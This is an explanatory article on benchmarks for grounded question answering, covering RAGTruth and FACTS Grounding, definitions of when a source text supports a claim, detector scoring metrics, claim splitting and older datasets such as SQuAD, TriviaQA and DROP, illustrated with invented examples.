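# Benchmarks for Grounded Question Answering over Long Contexts: RAGTruth, FACTS Grounding and Their Source Datasets

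## What a grounding benchmark contains and how it is scored

A grounding benchmark tests whether a language model's answers keep to a text supplied with the question. People use models to answer questions about contracts, medical papers and company accounts, where a plausible answer is of little use unless the document supports it. Models sometimes misreport the document or add details that it does not contain. Researchers in this field call both failures hallucinations, and they have built public datasets to count them and to test programs that detect them.

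*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the FACTS Grounding dataset, which Google researchers use to rank models by how often their responses keep to a document. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses from six models, in which people marked the unsupported words.

### The parts of a test item

An invented example shows the parts. The source text is the warranty of a kettle:

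> This warranty covers the K2 kettle for 24 months from the date of purchase. The manufacturer will repair or replace a kettle with a fault in materials or workmanship. The customer pays the postage to the service centre. The warranty does not cover damage from limescale.

The question is how long the warranty lasts and what happens when a customer sends in a faulty kettle. An instruction tells the model to use only the warranty. The model writes this response:

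> The warranty lasts 24 months from purchase, and the manufacturer pays the postage to the service centre. Repairs take about ten working days.

The response makes three claims. The source text supports the 24 months. It contradicts the claim about postage, which is therefore a conflict. It contains nothing about repair times, so the ten working days are baseless information. They are a hallucination even if the service centre does take ten days, because nobody could confirm the figure from the warranty. A response is grounded only if the source text supports every factual claim in it, so this one is judged "not grounded".

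In one public FACTS Grounding item, the source text is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and what they mean for the people who now do the job. The instruction ends with "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." For question-answering items, RAGTruth's prompt supplies three passages and a fixed sentence for the model to use when the passages do not contain the answer. A response that declines to answer can thus be grounded, and so can a vague one, so a model could score well by writing almost nothing. To prevent this, FACTS Grounding also checks whether the response addresses the request and counts it as inaccurate if it does not.

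### Source text and parametric knowledge

Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The longest source texts in FACTS Grounding have 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, and the average is 2,500 tokens. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents a dataset called TRIVIA+ and gives its lengths in characters. The maximum is 94,000 characters, or about 23,500 tokens, which is shorter than the FACTS Grounding maximum. Such conversions are rough because models divide text differently. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for one model and 555,000 for another.

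A model's context window is the amount of text it can use while writing a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that the response itself takes up part of this space. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. A source text of 32,000 tokens fills about 3% of either window, so current models can fit any FACTS Grounding document in full.

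Besides the text in its context window, a model can draw on its parametric knowledge, which is the facts it stored during training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* with a language model called BART. When they gave BART the opening words "The Sun" and no document, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

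The same paper named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. In the 2020 system, the search covered 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and BART wrote the answers. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one dataset, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. They presented this as an advantage over systems that can only copy words from a passage. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but a grounding test would count any that came from BART's parameters alone as hallucinations, even though they were correct.

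Keeping to a text and knowing facts are separable abilities, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured each one. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same on grounding (69.0% and 69.9%), but Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher on factual questions asked without a document (76.4% against 30.7%).

Grounding benchmarks also do not measure search quality. RAGTruth fixes the passages in advance, and FACTS Grounding supplies a whole document with no search step, so no model loses points because a search engine returned the wrong page.

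### Tests for writers and tests for detectors

FACTS Grounding and RAGTruth contain similar material but measure different things. FACTS Grounding supplies instructions, documents and requests, and each model under test generates new responses to them. Judge models, which are language models prompted to grade another model's response, then classify each response as grounded or not. The resulting score applies to the model that generated the responses.

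RAGTruth supplies responses as well as source texts, along with human labels that mark the hallucinations. It tests detectors, which are programs that take a source text and a finished response and look for hallucinations in the response. A detector's score depends on how well its output matches the labels.

Surveys make the same distinction but use different names for it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates "hallucination evaluation benchmarks", which assess models, from "hallucination detection benchmarks", which assess detection methods. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) calls the two types generative and discriminative.

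A model's results as a writer and as a detector are easy to confuse, partly because one family of models can appear in both roles. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 is a writer, and annotators found hallucinations in 406 of its 2,965 responses. A later version, GPT-4-turbo, is one of the detectors, with an F1 score (defined below) of 63.4%. That score measures how well it detects errors in existing text, so the statement "GPT-4 scored 63% on RAGTruth" would not mean that a third of its answers were ungrounded, though it could easily be read that way.

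RAGTruth is a benchmark for hallucination detectors, but its labels also measure how often the six models that wrote its responses hallucinated. Measuring a newer model this way would require people to label new responses. FACTS Grounding is a benchmark for models that write responses, but it relies on judge models to detect whether those responses are grounded. Jacovi and colleagues chose the judges' prompts by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels on 402 responses, which amounts to a small detector benchmark.

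### Measuring a detector

Suppose that people have labelled 100 responses and found 80 grounded and 20 not. A detector then gives its own verdict on each:

| | Detector: grounded | Detector: not grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: grounded | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| People: not grounded | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 85 out of 100. The other common measures are computed for one class at a time, called the positive class. Precision is the share of the detector's positive verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of actual positives that the detector finds. The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the detector wrongly calls positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). According to Google's developer documentation, F1 stays close to the worse of the two when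 they are far apart.

| Measure | Positive = not grounded | Positive = grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 15/25 = 60.0% | 70/75 = 93.3% |
| Recall | 15/20 = 75.0% | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| False-positive rate | 10/80 = 12.5% | 5/20 = 25.0% |
| F1 | 66.7% | 90.3% |

Both columns describe the same 100 verdicts. The choice matters when reading the literature because RAGTruth's detector scores count hallucinated responses as positive, while FACTS Grounding counts grounded ones as positive. A false positive is therefore a grounded response flagged as hallucinated in RAGTruth, but a hallucinated response accepted as grounded in FACTS Grounding.

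A detector that labels every response grounded finds none of the 20 errors, but its accuracy is 80% because it is right about all 80 grounded responses. That is only five points below the accuracy of the detector in the table. Chen uses the same 80:20 split in *Evaluation Criteria (for binary classification)* to warn that the largest class can dominate overall accuracy. The detector's F1 for the grounded class is also misleadingly high, at 88.9%.

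Macro-F1 makes this problem visible because it is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. The detector in the table gets (66.7 + 90.3) / 2 = 78.5%. The useless detector gets 44.4% because its F1 for the ungrounded class is zero. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random guessing between two classes can reach at most 50% macro-F1, which serves as a baseline.

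Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge with different prompts, and one that gave it higher accuracy also made it much worse at catching ungrounded responses. With a prompt modelled on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 83.7% but passed 98.4% of the ungrounded responses, and its macro-F1 was 47.0%. With a prompt that required a label for every sentence, its accuracy was lower, at 80.5%, but it passed only 32.3% of the ungrounded responses and its macro-F1 rose to 69.7%.

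Opitz points out that macro-F1 still depends on how common each class is. If the example had 40 ungrounded responses instead of 20, and the detector still caught three-quarters of them, its macro-F1 would rise from 78.5% to 81.3% with no change in the detector. Scores from datasets with different shares of hallucinations are therefore not directly comparable. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. It gives 78.9% for the table above, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two formulas can differ by as much as 50 percentage points, and that the choice between them can change which detector ranks first. The figures for the FACTS Grounding judges use the first formula, the plain average of the per-class F1 scores.

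### Whole responses, sentences and spans

The example so far has one verdict per response. FACTS Grounding reports its results this way, and a single ungrounded claim is enough to fail a response. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a response with ten claims would pass 82% of the time and one with thirty claims 55% of the time. Two models with the same error rate per claim can therefore get quite different scores if one writes more.

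Labelling each sentence gives more detail. TRIVIA+ has four sentence labels (supported, contradicted, not mentioned and supplementary), and supplementary sentences count as faithful to the source text. The annotators' majority vote decides each sentence's label, and the sentence labels then determine one label for the response. Some of the FACTS Grounding judge prompts also label each sentence and include a label for sentences that need no evidence, such as greetings and opinions. Sentence labels can hide a correct claim. In the kettle response, the first sentence joins a supported claim to one that conflicts with the source, so both sentences fail and the labels don't show that the 24 months is correct.

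A span is a marked stretch of words within a response, and it can show which words are at fault. In the kettle response, an annotator would mark "the manufacturer pays the postage" and "Repairs take about ten working days", but not the 24 months. RAGTruth has span labels. In one of its items, the passages recommend weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy for the best 3D ultrasound pictures, the response gives weeks 20 to 32, and the annotators marked only that phrase as a conflict.

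Niu and colleagues scored a detector on spans by counting the characters its marks shared with the human ones. Suppose a detector marks only "ten working days" in the kettle response's second sentence. All 16 of those characters lie inside the 35-character human span, so for that sentence its precision is 100% and its recall 46%, even though it found the right claim. Marking too much text lowers precision instead of recall. Span scores therefore tend to be much lower than response scores. On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo's F1 was 63.4% by whole response and 28.3% by span.

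Span-level labels can be converted into response-level labels, since a single marked span is enough to classify the whole response as ungrounded. The reverse is not possible, because a response-level label does not record which words were at fault.

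## When a source text supports a claim

Whether a response is grounded depends on what counts as support, which can range from a word-for-word match to a reasonable guess. The kettle warranty gives its period as 24 months, so it clearly supports the claim "the warranty lasts two years." Its support for "the customer pays for repairs to limescale damage" is more doubtful, because it excludes that damage but doesn't specify who pays, though the customer probably does. Researchers have defined support in several ways, and claims like this count as supported under some definitions but not others.

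### Three definitions

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposes a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Its core test applies to standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can understand once they know the time of speaking. A proposition s is attributable to a set of passages P if "a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the statement "According to P, s".

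Many sentences in a conversation do not stand alone. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The test then applies to a paraphrase that restores the missing details, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' came out". Rashkin and colleagues call this paraphrase an explicature. A sentence meets the full definition under four conditions:

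- the system supplies P along with the sentence;
- the sentence makes sense in its context;
- its explicature is a standalone proposition;
- a generic hearer would affirm the explicature with "According to P" in front of it.

The instructions required human raters to fail any response that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. In one example, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, so a response that says "late 1904" fails.

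Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined the older idea of textual entailment for a competition between language-processing systems, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The usual wording now is in NIST's guidelines for a later round, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011): a text T entails a hypothesis H if people who read T would normally conclude that H is "most likely true". The reader may use background knowledge, but that knowledge must not be enough to establish H without T.

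Textual entailment differs from logical entailment, in which a hypothesis H must be true whenever the text T is. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a set of axioms logically entails even an obscure theorem, although no ordinary reader could infer the theorem from the axioms. Conversely, "most of the passengers survived" textually entails that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have written "all". They revised the definition so that T entails H relative to a group of readers if a typical member who reads T would be justified in inferring H from it.

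The third definition sorts failures by where the unsupported material comes from. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary hallucinated if it contains a span that the document does not support, either directly or by inference. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that the document does not contain.

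People often treat intrinsic hallucinations as conflicts and extrinsic ones as baseless information, but the two divisions only partly overlap. Claims about the kettle can fall into all four combinations:

| | Conflict | Baseless information |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (reuses the source's material) | The manufacturer pays the postage. | The service centre removes limescale. |
| Extrinsic (adds new material) | The warranty lasts five years. | Repairs take about ten working days. |

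The mismatch also appears in Maynez and colleagues' examples. One summary called the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which they class as intrinsic although the article only fails to confirm it. Another gave his first name as Nigel, which they class as extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article, even though the article gives a different first name.

### Knowledge, arithmetic and inference

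Models sometimes add a true fact that the source text lacks:

> Source text: The orchestra plays in Lyon on 4 May.
>
> Claim: Lyon lies where the Rhône meets the Saône.

The concert notice does not support this claim under any of the three definitions. Nobody could sensibly put "according to the concert notice" in front of it, and a reader who knows it is true learned that from another source. Maynez and colleagues would call it a factual hallucination.

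"The orchestra plays in France on 4 May" is harder to judge, because the reader needs some geography as well as the notice. Korman and colleagues accept a similar inference from Paris to France, since readers typically know where Paris is. They also consider a man from Tauranga. New Zealanders would infer that he is from New Zealand, but many other readers could not, so the verdict depends on the reader. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and a rater who took this literally might reject even the claim about France.

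Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) created a separate class for such cases, called Out-Dependent, in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not logically imply it, but the document and external knowledge together do. In their example, an article mentions Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets and a summary credits him with six Masters wins. Only a reader who knows that a green jacket stands for a Masters win can confirm the summary. The definition also covers the sentence about Lyon's rivers, since external knowledge implies it without the document. The class therefore mixes facts that build on the source text with facts unrelated to it.

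Arithmetic causes less trouble:

> Source text: The ferry carried 178 passengers on Saturday and 201 on Sunday.
>
> Claim: The ferry carried 379 passengers over the weekend.

AIS explicitly allows arithmetic, and this sum is easy. Disagreements usually concern the assumptions behind it. Here, anyone who travelled on both days is counted twice, so 379 is the right number of journeys but may be too high for the number of people. Rashkin and colleagues add the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. A rater has to know that the trilogy consists of those films and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. The same applies to counting. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the number never appears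 in the source.

The definitions differ more over long calculations. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark for the individual steps of a model's reasoning, accepts any valid deduction from the supplied text. By that rule, a loan agreement supports a correct figure for the total interest over 20 years. The agreement might not textually entail that figure, because a typical reader could not work it out.

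An inference can also be likely without being certain:

> Source text: Ms Okafor, the head of sales, resigned on Monday. By Wednesday Mr Lund was chairing the sales meetings.
>
> Claim: Mr Lund succeeded Ms Okafor as head of sales.

Definitions of support differ in how certain an inference must be. The 2005 PASCAL guidelines required annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. One of their texts describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the guidelines treat this as support for the claim that he died in 1993, even though he could have died of his wounds the following year. Korman and colleagues use a stricter standard. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, a reader may conclude that he probably lost, but not that he lost. AIS refers to a "chosen level of confidence" without fixing that level, although its instructions to raters require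 every part of a response to follow directly from the source.

People also differ in how strictly they judge support. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes earlier research in which some annotators accepted small, plausible additions as implied while others rejected them. More careful reading would not remove that disagreement, because both groups understand the text and differ only in what they accept as implied.

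A dropped hedge changes a claim's strength:

> Source text: The tablets may cause drowsiness.
>
> Claim: The tablets cause drowsiness.

The claim fails under AIS because it changes a detail, and under entailment because a possible effect is not necessarily a likely one. Pham and colleagues' error category "Overreaching Claim" includes treating a possibility as a certainty. Some readers would still accept the claim, since people say that a medicine "causes drowsiness" when it affects only some patients. The claim is also hard to classify. It is intrinsic because it misrepresents material in the source, but it is baseless information rather than a conflict because "may" does not rule out "does".

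### Scattered, faulty and missing evidence

Sometimes no single passage supports a claim, but two passages together do:

> Source text: (page 3) Only staff on grade 5 or above may book the company flat. (page 41) Apprentices are on grade 2.
>
> Claim: Apprentices may not book the company flat.

The definitions all allow several passages to support a claim together. In AIS, the source text P can have several parts, and Pham and colleagues explicitly include facts combined across passages. Readers disagree when they cannot be sure the passages concern the same person or thing. In one item from Rashkin and colleagues, the response named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, while the passage used only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five raters marked the response not attributable.

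A detector that reads the source text in pieces can miss support that is spread over several sentences. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the rules for a free trial. The evidence for one claim lies in three sentences, but the paper's detector first compares the claim with overlapping windows of two sentences and labels it "not in context" for every window. The claim gets the right label only when a judge model reads the whole text.

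Text far from a supporting passage can also remove support for a claim. If a rule on page 60 allows apprentices to book the flat in August, the claim above is no longer correct as written. Korman and colleagues call textual entailment nonmonotonic because adding to a text can cancel something it previously entailed. A reader who has found a supporting passage therefore still has to check for exceptions elsewhere.

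The source text may itself be wrong:

> Source text: Visitors first climbed the Eiffel Tower in 1899.
>
> Claim: The Eiffel Tower opened to visitors in 1899.

If the source says the tower opened in 1899, an answer that repeats that date is grounded, even though the tower opened in 1889. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source was correct. Textual entailment is usually defined by what a reader would infer is "most likely true", which works less well here because a reader who knows the right date would not infer that about 1899. Korman and colleagues avoid the problem by separating inference from belief. From "the moon is made of green cheese", a reader can infer that it is made of cheese without believing either statement. A model that silently corrected the year to 1889 would give a true answer that conflicts with the source. Giving the source's date and adding that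 the real one is 1889 would probably help the user most, but the source would not support the correction.

Support is harder to judge when a source contradicts itself. Suppose a timetable gives the last bus as 22:10 on one page and 22:40 on another, and a response gives only 22:10. Korman and colleagues hold that if a witness claims to have been in two places at the same time, the testimony entails each statement. By that reasoning, the response is supported. The AIS instructions suggest that it isn't, because it leaves out important context. Defining support as logical implication doesn't settle the question, since contradictory premises imply everything. Ding and colleagues, who use that definition, removed self-contradictory documents from their dataset. A response can avoid the problem by reporting both times.

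Finally, the source text may not contain an answer:

> Source text: The museum opens at 10 am from Tuesday to Sunday.
>
> Claim (the user asked about ticket prices): The text does not give a ticket price.

The claim that the text gives no price has no specific passage to cite as P. A reader can still confirm it by reading the whole text, so penalising it would be odd. If the text did contain a price, the same claim would be an error, which Pham and colleagues call "Evidence Neglect". "Admission is free" would be baseless, because a text can omit a price that exists.

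A response could also avoid the question by repeating the opening hours. It would pass AIS because AIS raters are instructed to ignore relevance. Questions can also contain false premises, such as "Why is the museum open on Mondays?" *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tests whether models accept false premises by giving them data about a neighbourhood and then making a false statement that contradicts the data. Some models accept the statement.

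### Strict and loose rules

Many of these disagreements are about whether a response may use knowledge from outside the source text. Yu and colleagues argue that only the supplied text should count as evidence. Anyone can then check every claim by reading the documents, which matters if a company has to audit its system. Their example is a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so what a model learned in training may be out of date or apply to a different plan.

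Maynez and colleagues favour a looser rule for summaries, and would accept additions that are true and improve the summary. People who write summaries naturally draw on what they know, and a sports report is better if its author understands the game. A journalist may write "President Obama" even if the article never directly says that Obama is president.

In their data, this tolerance made only a modest difference. The best model they tested produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, and accepting true additions raised the figure to 34.7%. More than 90% of that model's hallucinations were false. The models they tested date from 2020 or earlier. Ding and colleagues studied newer ones, including GPT-5, and found that about 9% of summary sentences on average were Out-Dependent, so the verdict on them depends on the rule. Their summaries had about five sentences each. If Out-Dependent sentences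 occurred at random, more than a third of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one. A benchmark that fails a response for a single unsupported claim could therefore give quite different scores under the two rules.

The loose rule also takes more work to apply, because someone has to check whether each addition is true. Ding and colleagues, for example, required annotators to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label. The rule's boundary is also unclear, since people differ on what counts as "common knowledge".

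However, raters still need judgement to apply a strict rule. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that raters inevitably use their own knowledge of the world. On conversational questions, pairs of their trained raters agreed 89% of the time about attribution, but individual raters agreed with an expert consensus only 78% of the time. The experts tended to be harsher where the wording was vague. *SimInter* (2026) gives a starker example, in which three annotators marked 24.8%, 41.9% and 68.6% of claims as "Supported". The strictest seems to have wanted nearly the same words as in the evidence, while the others accepted paraphrases. All three found at least partial support for 88.6% or more of the claims, so they disagreed mainly about how much support was enough.

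Which rule applies should arguably depend on the instruction given to the model. Adding a true fact from outside the source violates an instruction not to use outside knowledge, but not a request for a good summary. Benchmarks can also record enough detail for users to apply either rule. Perez labels each claim by whether it comes from the supplied data or from training, and separately by whether it is correct. Other datasets mark some doubtful cases. RAGTruth has tags for disputed spans, FaithBench (a collection of labelled summaries) has intermediate labels, and TRIVIA+ has a "supplementary" label.

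### Splitting a response into claims

All these tests apply to a single claim, but a sentence in a response may contain several. Yu and colleagues divide a response into sentences and have a language model break each sentence into claims. Each claim must make sense without the rest of the response, so the model replaces pronouns with names and restores omitted words. The claim must also keep qualifiers such as "not", "may", quantities and dates. The model does not see the source text at this stage, so the source cannot influence how it words the claims.

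In the free-trial example, one long sentence becomes five claims. The source text supports two of them, contradicts two and contains nothing about the fifth. As in FACTS Grounding, a single unsupported claim fails the whole response, so this response fails.

A score based on the share of supported claims depends on how finely each sentence is split into claims. Suppose a response describes someone as "a Danish nurse who joined in 2019 and left in 2021", and only the last date is wrong. If the description counts as one claim, the response scores 0%. If it is split into nationality, profession, joining date and leaving date, the response scores 75%. The response fails either way if a single error is enough to fail it, but comparing percentages means little unless everyone splits the text in the same way.

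A bad split can also reverse the verdict. If the splitter turns "the tablets may cause drowsiness" into "the tablets cause drowsiness", a grounded response fails because of the splitter's error. An ungrounded response can pass if the split drops the connection between two facts. Suppose a response says "The bridge closed because the river flooded", while the source text reports both events but blames the closure on a strike. The claims "the bridge closed" and "the river flooded" both pass, and the false causal claim is never checked. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries partly for this reason. Two statements can each be attributable and still mislead when a summary combines them, for instance by presenting events in the wrong order.

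Ambiguous sentences force the splitter to choose a meaning. Ding and colleagues discuss a summary in which a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source text supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. They label the sentence "Ambiguous" and record both verdicts. A splitter that writes only one reading, such as "the factory moved in 2007", determines the verdict before the claim is compared with the source text.

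## How these benchmarks differ from earlier question-answering datasets

Older question-answering datasets require few judgements about whether the source text supports an answer. Each question has a stored reference answer, usually a few words long, and a program compares the system's answer with it. This comparison is quick and repeatable, but it tests correctness rather than support. The older datasets are still relevant because several hallucination benchmarks took their questions and texts from them.

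### Six older datasets

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one, so every reference answer is a span of the paragraph.

In the original SQuAD, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant. To prevent this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed whaling treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the treaty. A system gets the point only if it declines to answer. The best system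 tested scored 66.3% on a measure of word overlap, compared with 89.5% for people and 48.9% for a program that declined every question. About half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting phrase that a crowdworker had picked out.

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the text, whereas real users usually ask because they have not seen it. *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses about a million questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Many are untidy, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". For each question, Bing found web pages and a program extracted about ten passages from them. Human editors then wrote an answer using only those passages, or marked the question as unanswerable.

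Natural Questions uses queries to Google. For each query, annotators looked at a Wikipedia page and marked a long answer, a part of the page with enough information to answer the question, and, where possible, a short answer inside it (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*).

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,956 questions and answers on 14 quiz websites, then searched Wikipedia and Bing for evidence. They kept only documents that contained the words of the answer, but a document can contain those words without supporting the answer. When a person checked a sample, the documents answered the question in 79.7% of cases for Wikipedia and 75.4% for other web pages.

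The last two datasets make the reading harder. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers two related Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that require both. One question is about the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the album "Apple" was released. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other shows that he sang in Malfunkshun. The crowdworkers also marked the sentences needed for each answer.

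Questions in DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) require counting, sorting or arithmetic. For example, one requires subtracting a painting's high estimate of $12 million from its sale price of $16.3 million, both given in the passage. Crowdworkers could submit a question only if an existing program failed to answer it.

Fisch and colleagues converted many datasets to a common format for a competition, which makes the lengths of five of these six easy to compare:

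| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Number of questions | Average text length in the 2019 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | 107,785 | 137 tokens |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers | 151,054 | Not included (same paragraphs as SQuAD) |
| MS MARCO | Bing queries | 1,010,916 | Not included |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | 95,956 | 784 tokens |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | 116,907 (competition version) | 153 tokens |
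| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | 112,779 | 232 tokens |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | 96,567 | 243 tokens |

The competition cut every text at 800 tokens, which mainly affected TriviaQA, whose full documents average 2,895 words. For Natural Questions it used only the long answer as the text, and for HotpotQA only the two paragraphs needed to answer the question. Most of these texts are far shorter than those in FACTS Grounding, which average 2,500 tokens.

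### Reading a text and finding one

In a reading-comprehension test, the system receives the passage along with the question. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question and must find the text in a large collection, such as all of Wikipedia. HotpotQA supports both. Its "distractor" setting supplies ten paragraphs, two that are needed to answer the question and eight that only resemble it. In its "full wiki" setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

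In an open-domain test, a wrong answer can come from a bad search or from misreading the text that was found. A system can also get full credit for answering from parametric knowledge alone, and some systems in open-domain comparisons do no searching at all. RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding are closer to reading comprehension tests, but in both, a claim counts only if the supplied text supports it.

### Scoring against a reference answer

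SQuAD popularised two measures, exact match and word-overlap F1. Exact match gives an answer full marks if it is identical to a reference answer, and zero otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer. F1 is calculated with the same formula as for detectors, but from the words in one answer instead of verdicts on many responses. If there are several reference answers, the best match counts. Both measures ignore capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

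Suppose the question is how long the kettle warranty lasts, and the only reference answer is "24 months":

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Two years | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| The warranty lasts 24 months from the date of purchase. | Yes | 0% | 40% |
| 12 months | No | 0% | 50% |

"Two years" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference answer. The full sentence has a recall of 100%, but only two of its eight counted words are in the reference answer, so its precision is 25%. The wrong answer scores higher than both because it contains "months". Dua and colleagues dealt with this last problem in DROP by giving an F1 of zero to any answer with the wrong number.

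Having several reference answers per question makes exact-match scoring less strict, and SQuAD has at least three for each test question. People still reached only 77.0% exact match on it. Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute most mismatches to the inclusion or omission of unimportant words, as when one answer is "monsoon trough" and another is "movement of the monsoon trough".

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often exact match rejects correct answers. They asked 12 systems 301 questions from an open-domain version of Natural Questions and got 1,490 different answers. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements. The judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, a third of the total.

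Exact match underrated systems that wrote long answers the most. With no retrieved passages or sample answers in its prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement, so exact match rejected about four-fifths of its correct answers. With 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt, it ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by exact match, at 33.9%, but first by human judgement, at 75.8%. DPR, which copies its answers from retrieved passages, had a smaller gap, scoring 45.9% by exact match and 58.8% by human judgement.

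About half of the 493 rejected answers had the same meaning as a reference answer. Another fifth answered questions with several right answers, and 15% differed from the reference in how specific they were, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960". Faults in the dataset, such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, accounted for 14%.

How closely word matching agrees with human judgement depends on the dataset. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared the two for five systems. On Natural Questions, the system that ranked last by word matching ranked third by human judgement. On TriviaQA, the two rankings were identical, and no system's two scores differed by more than five percentage points. TriviaQA accepts alternative names from Wikipedia as correct answers, which probably explains part of the closer agreement.

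A language model can also compare an answer with the reference answer and recognise many paraphrases. In Kamalloo and colleagues' test, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 137 of the 493 answers. However, better matching does not show whether a source text supports the answer.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

A source text with one mistake is enough to illustrate all four combinations of correct or incorrect and grounded or ungrounded:

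> Source text: Vincent van Gogh, a Belgian painter, completed *The Starry Night* in 1889.

Van Gogh was actually Dutch, and the painting now hangs in New York.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Van Gogh completed the painting in 1889. | The painting hangs in New York. |
| Incorrect | Van Gogh was Belgian. | The painting hangs in Paris. |

A comparison with accurate reference answers and a grounding test give different results for half of the table. Both accept "1889", but only the comparison accepts "New York", and only the grounding test accepts "Belgian".

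The difference is smaller in a dataset like SQuAD, because its reference answers come from the paragraph. A crowdworker with this source text would highlight "Belgian", so a system that answered "Dutch" would be marked wrong. Matching an answer to words from the text therefore partly tests grounding, but it fails in two situations that matter for the newer benchmarks.

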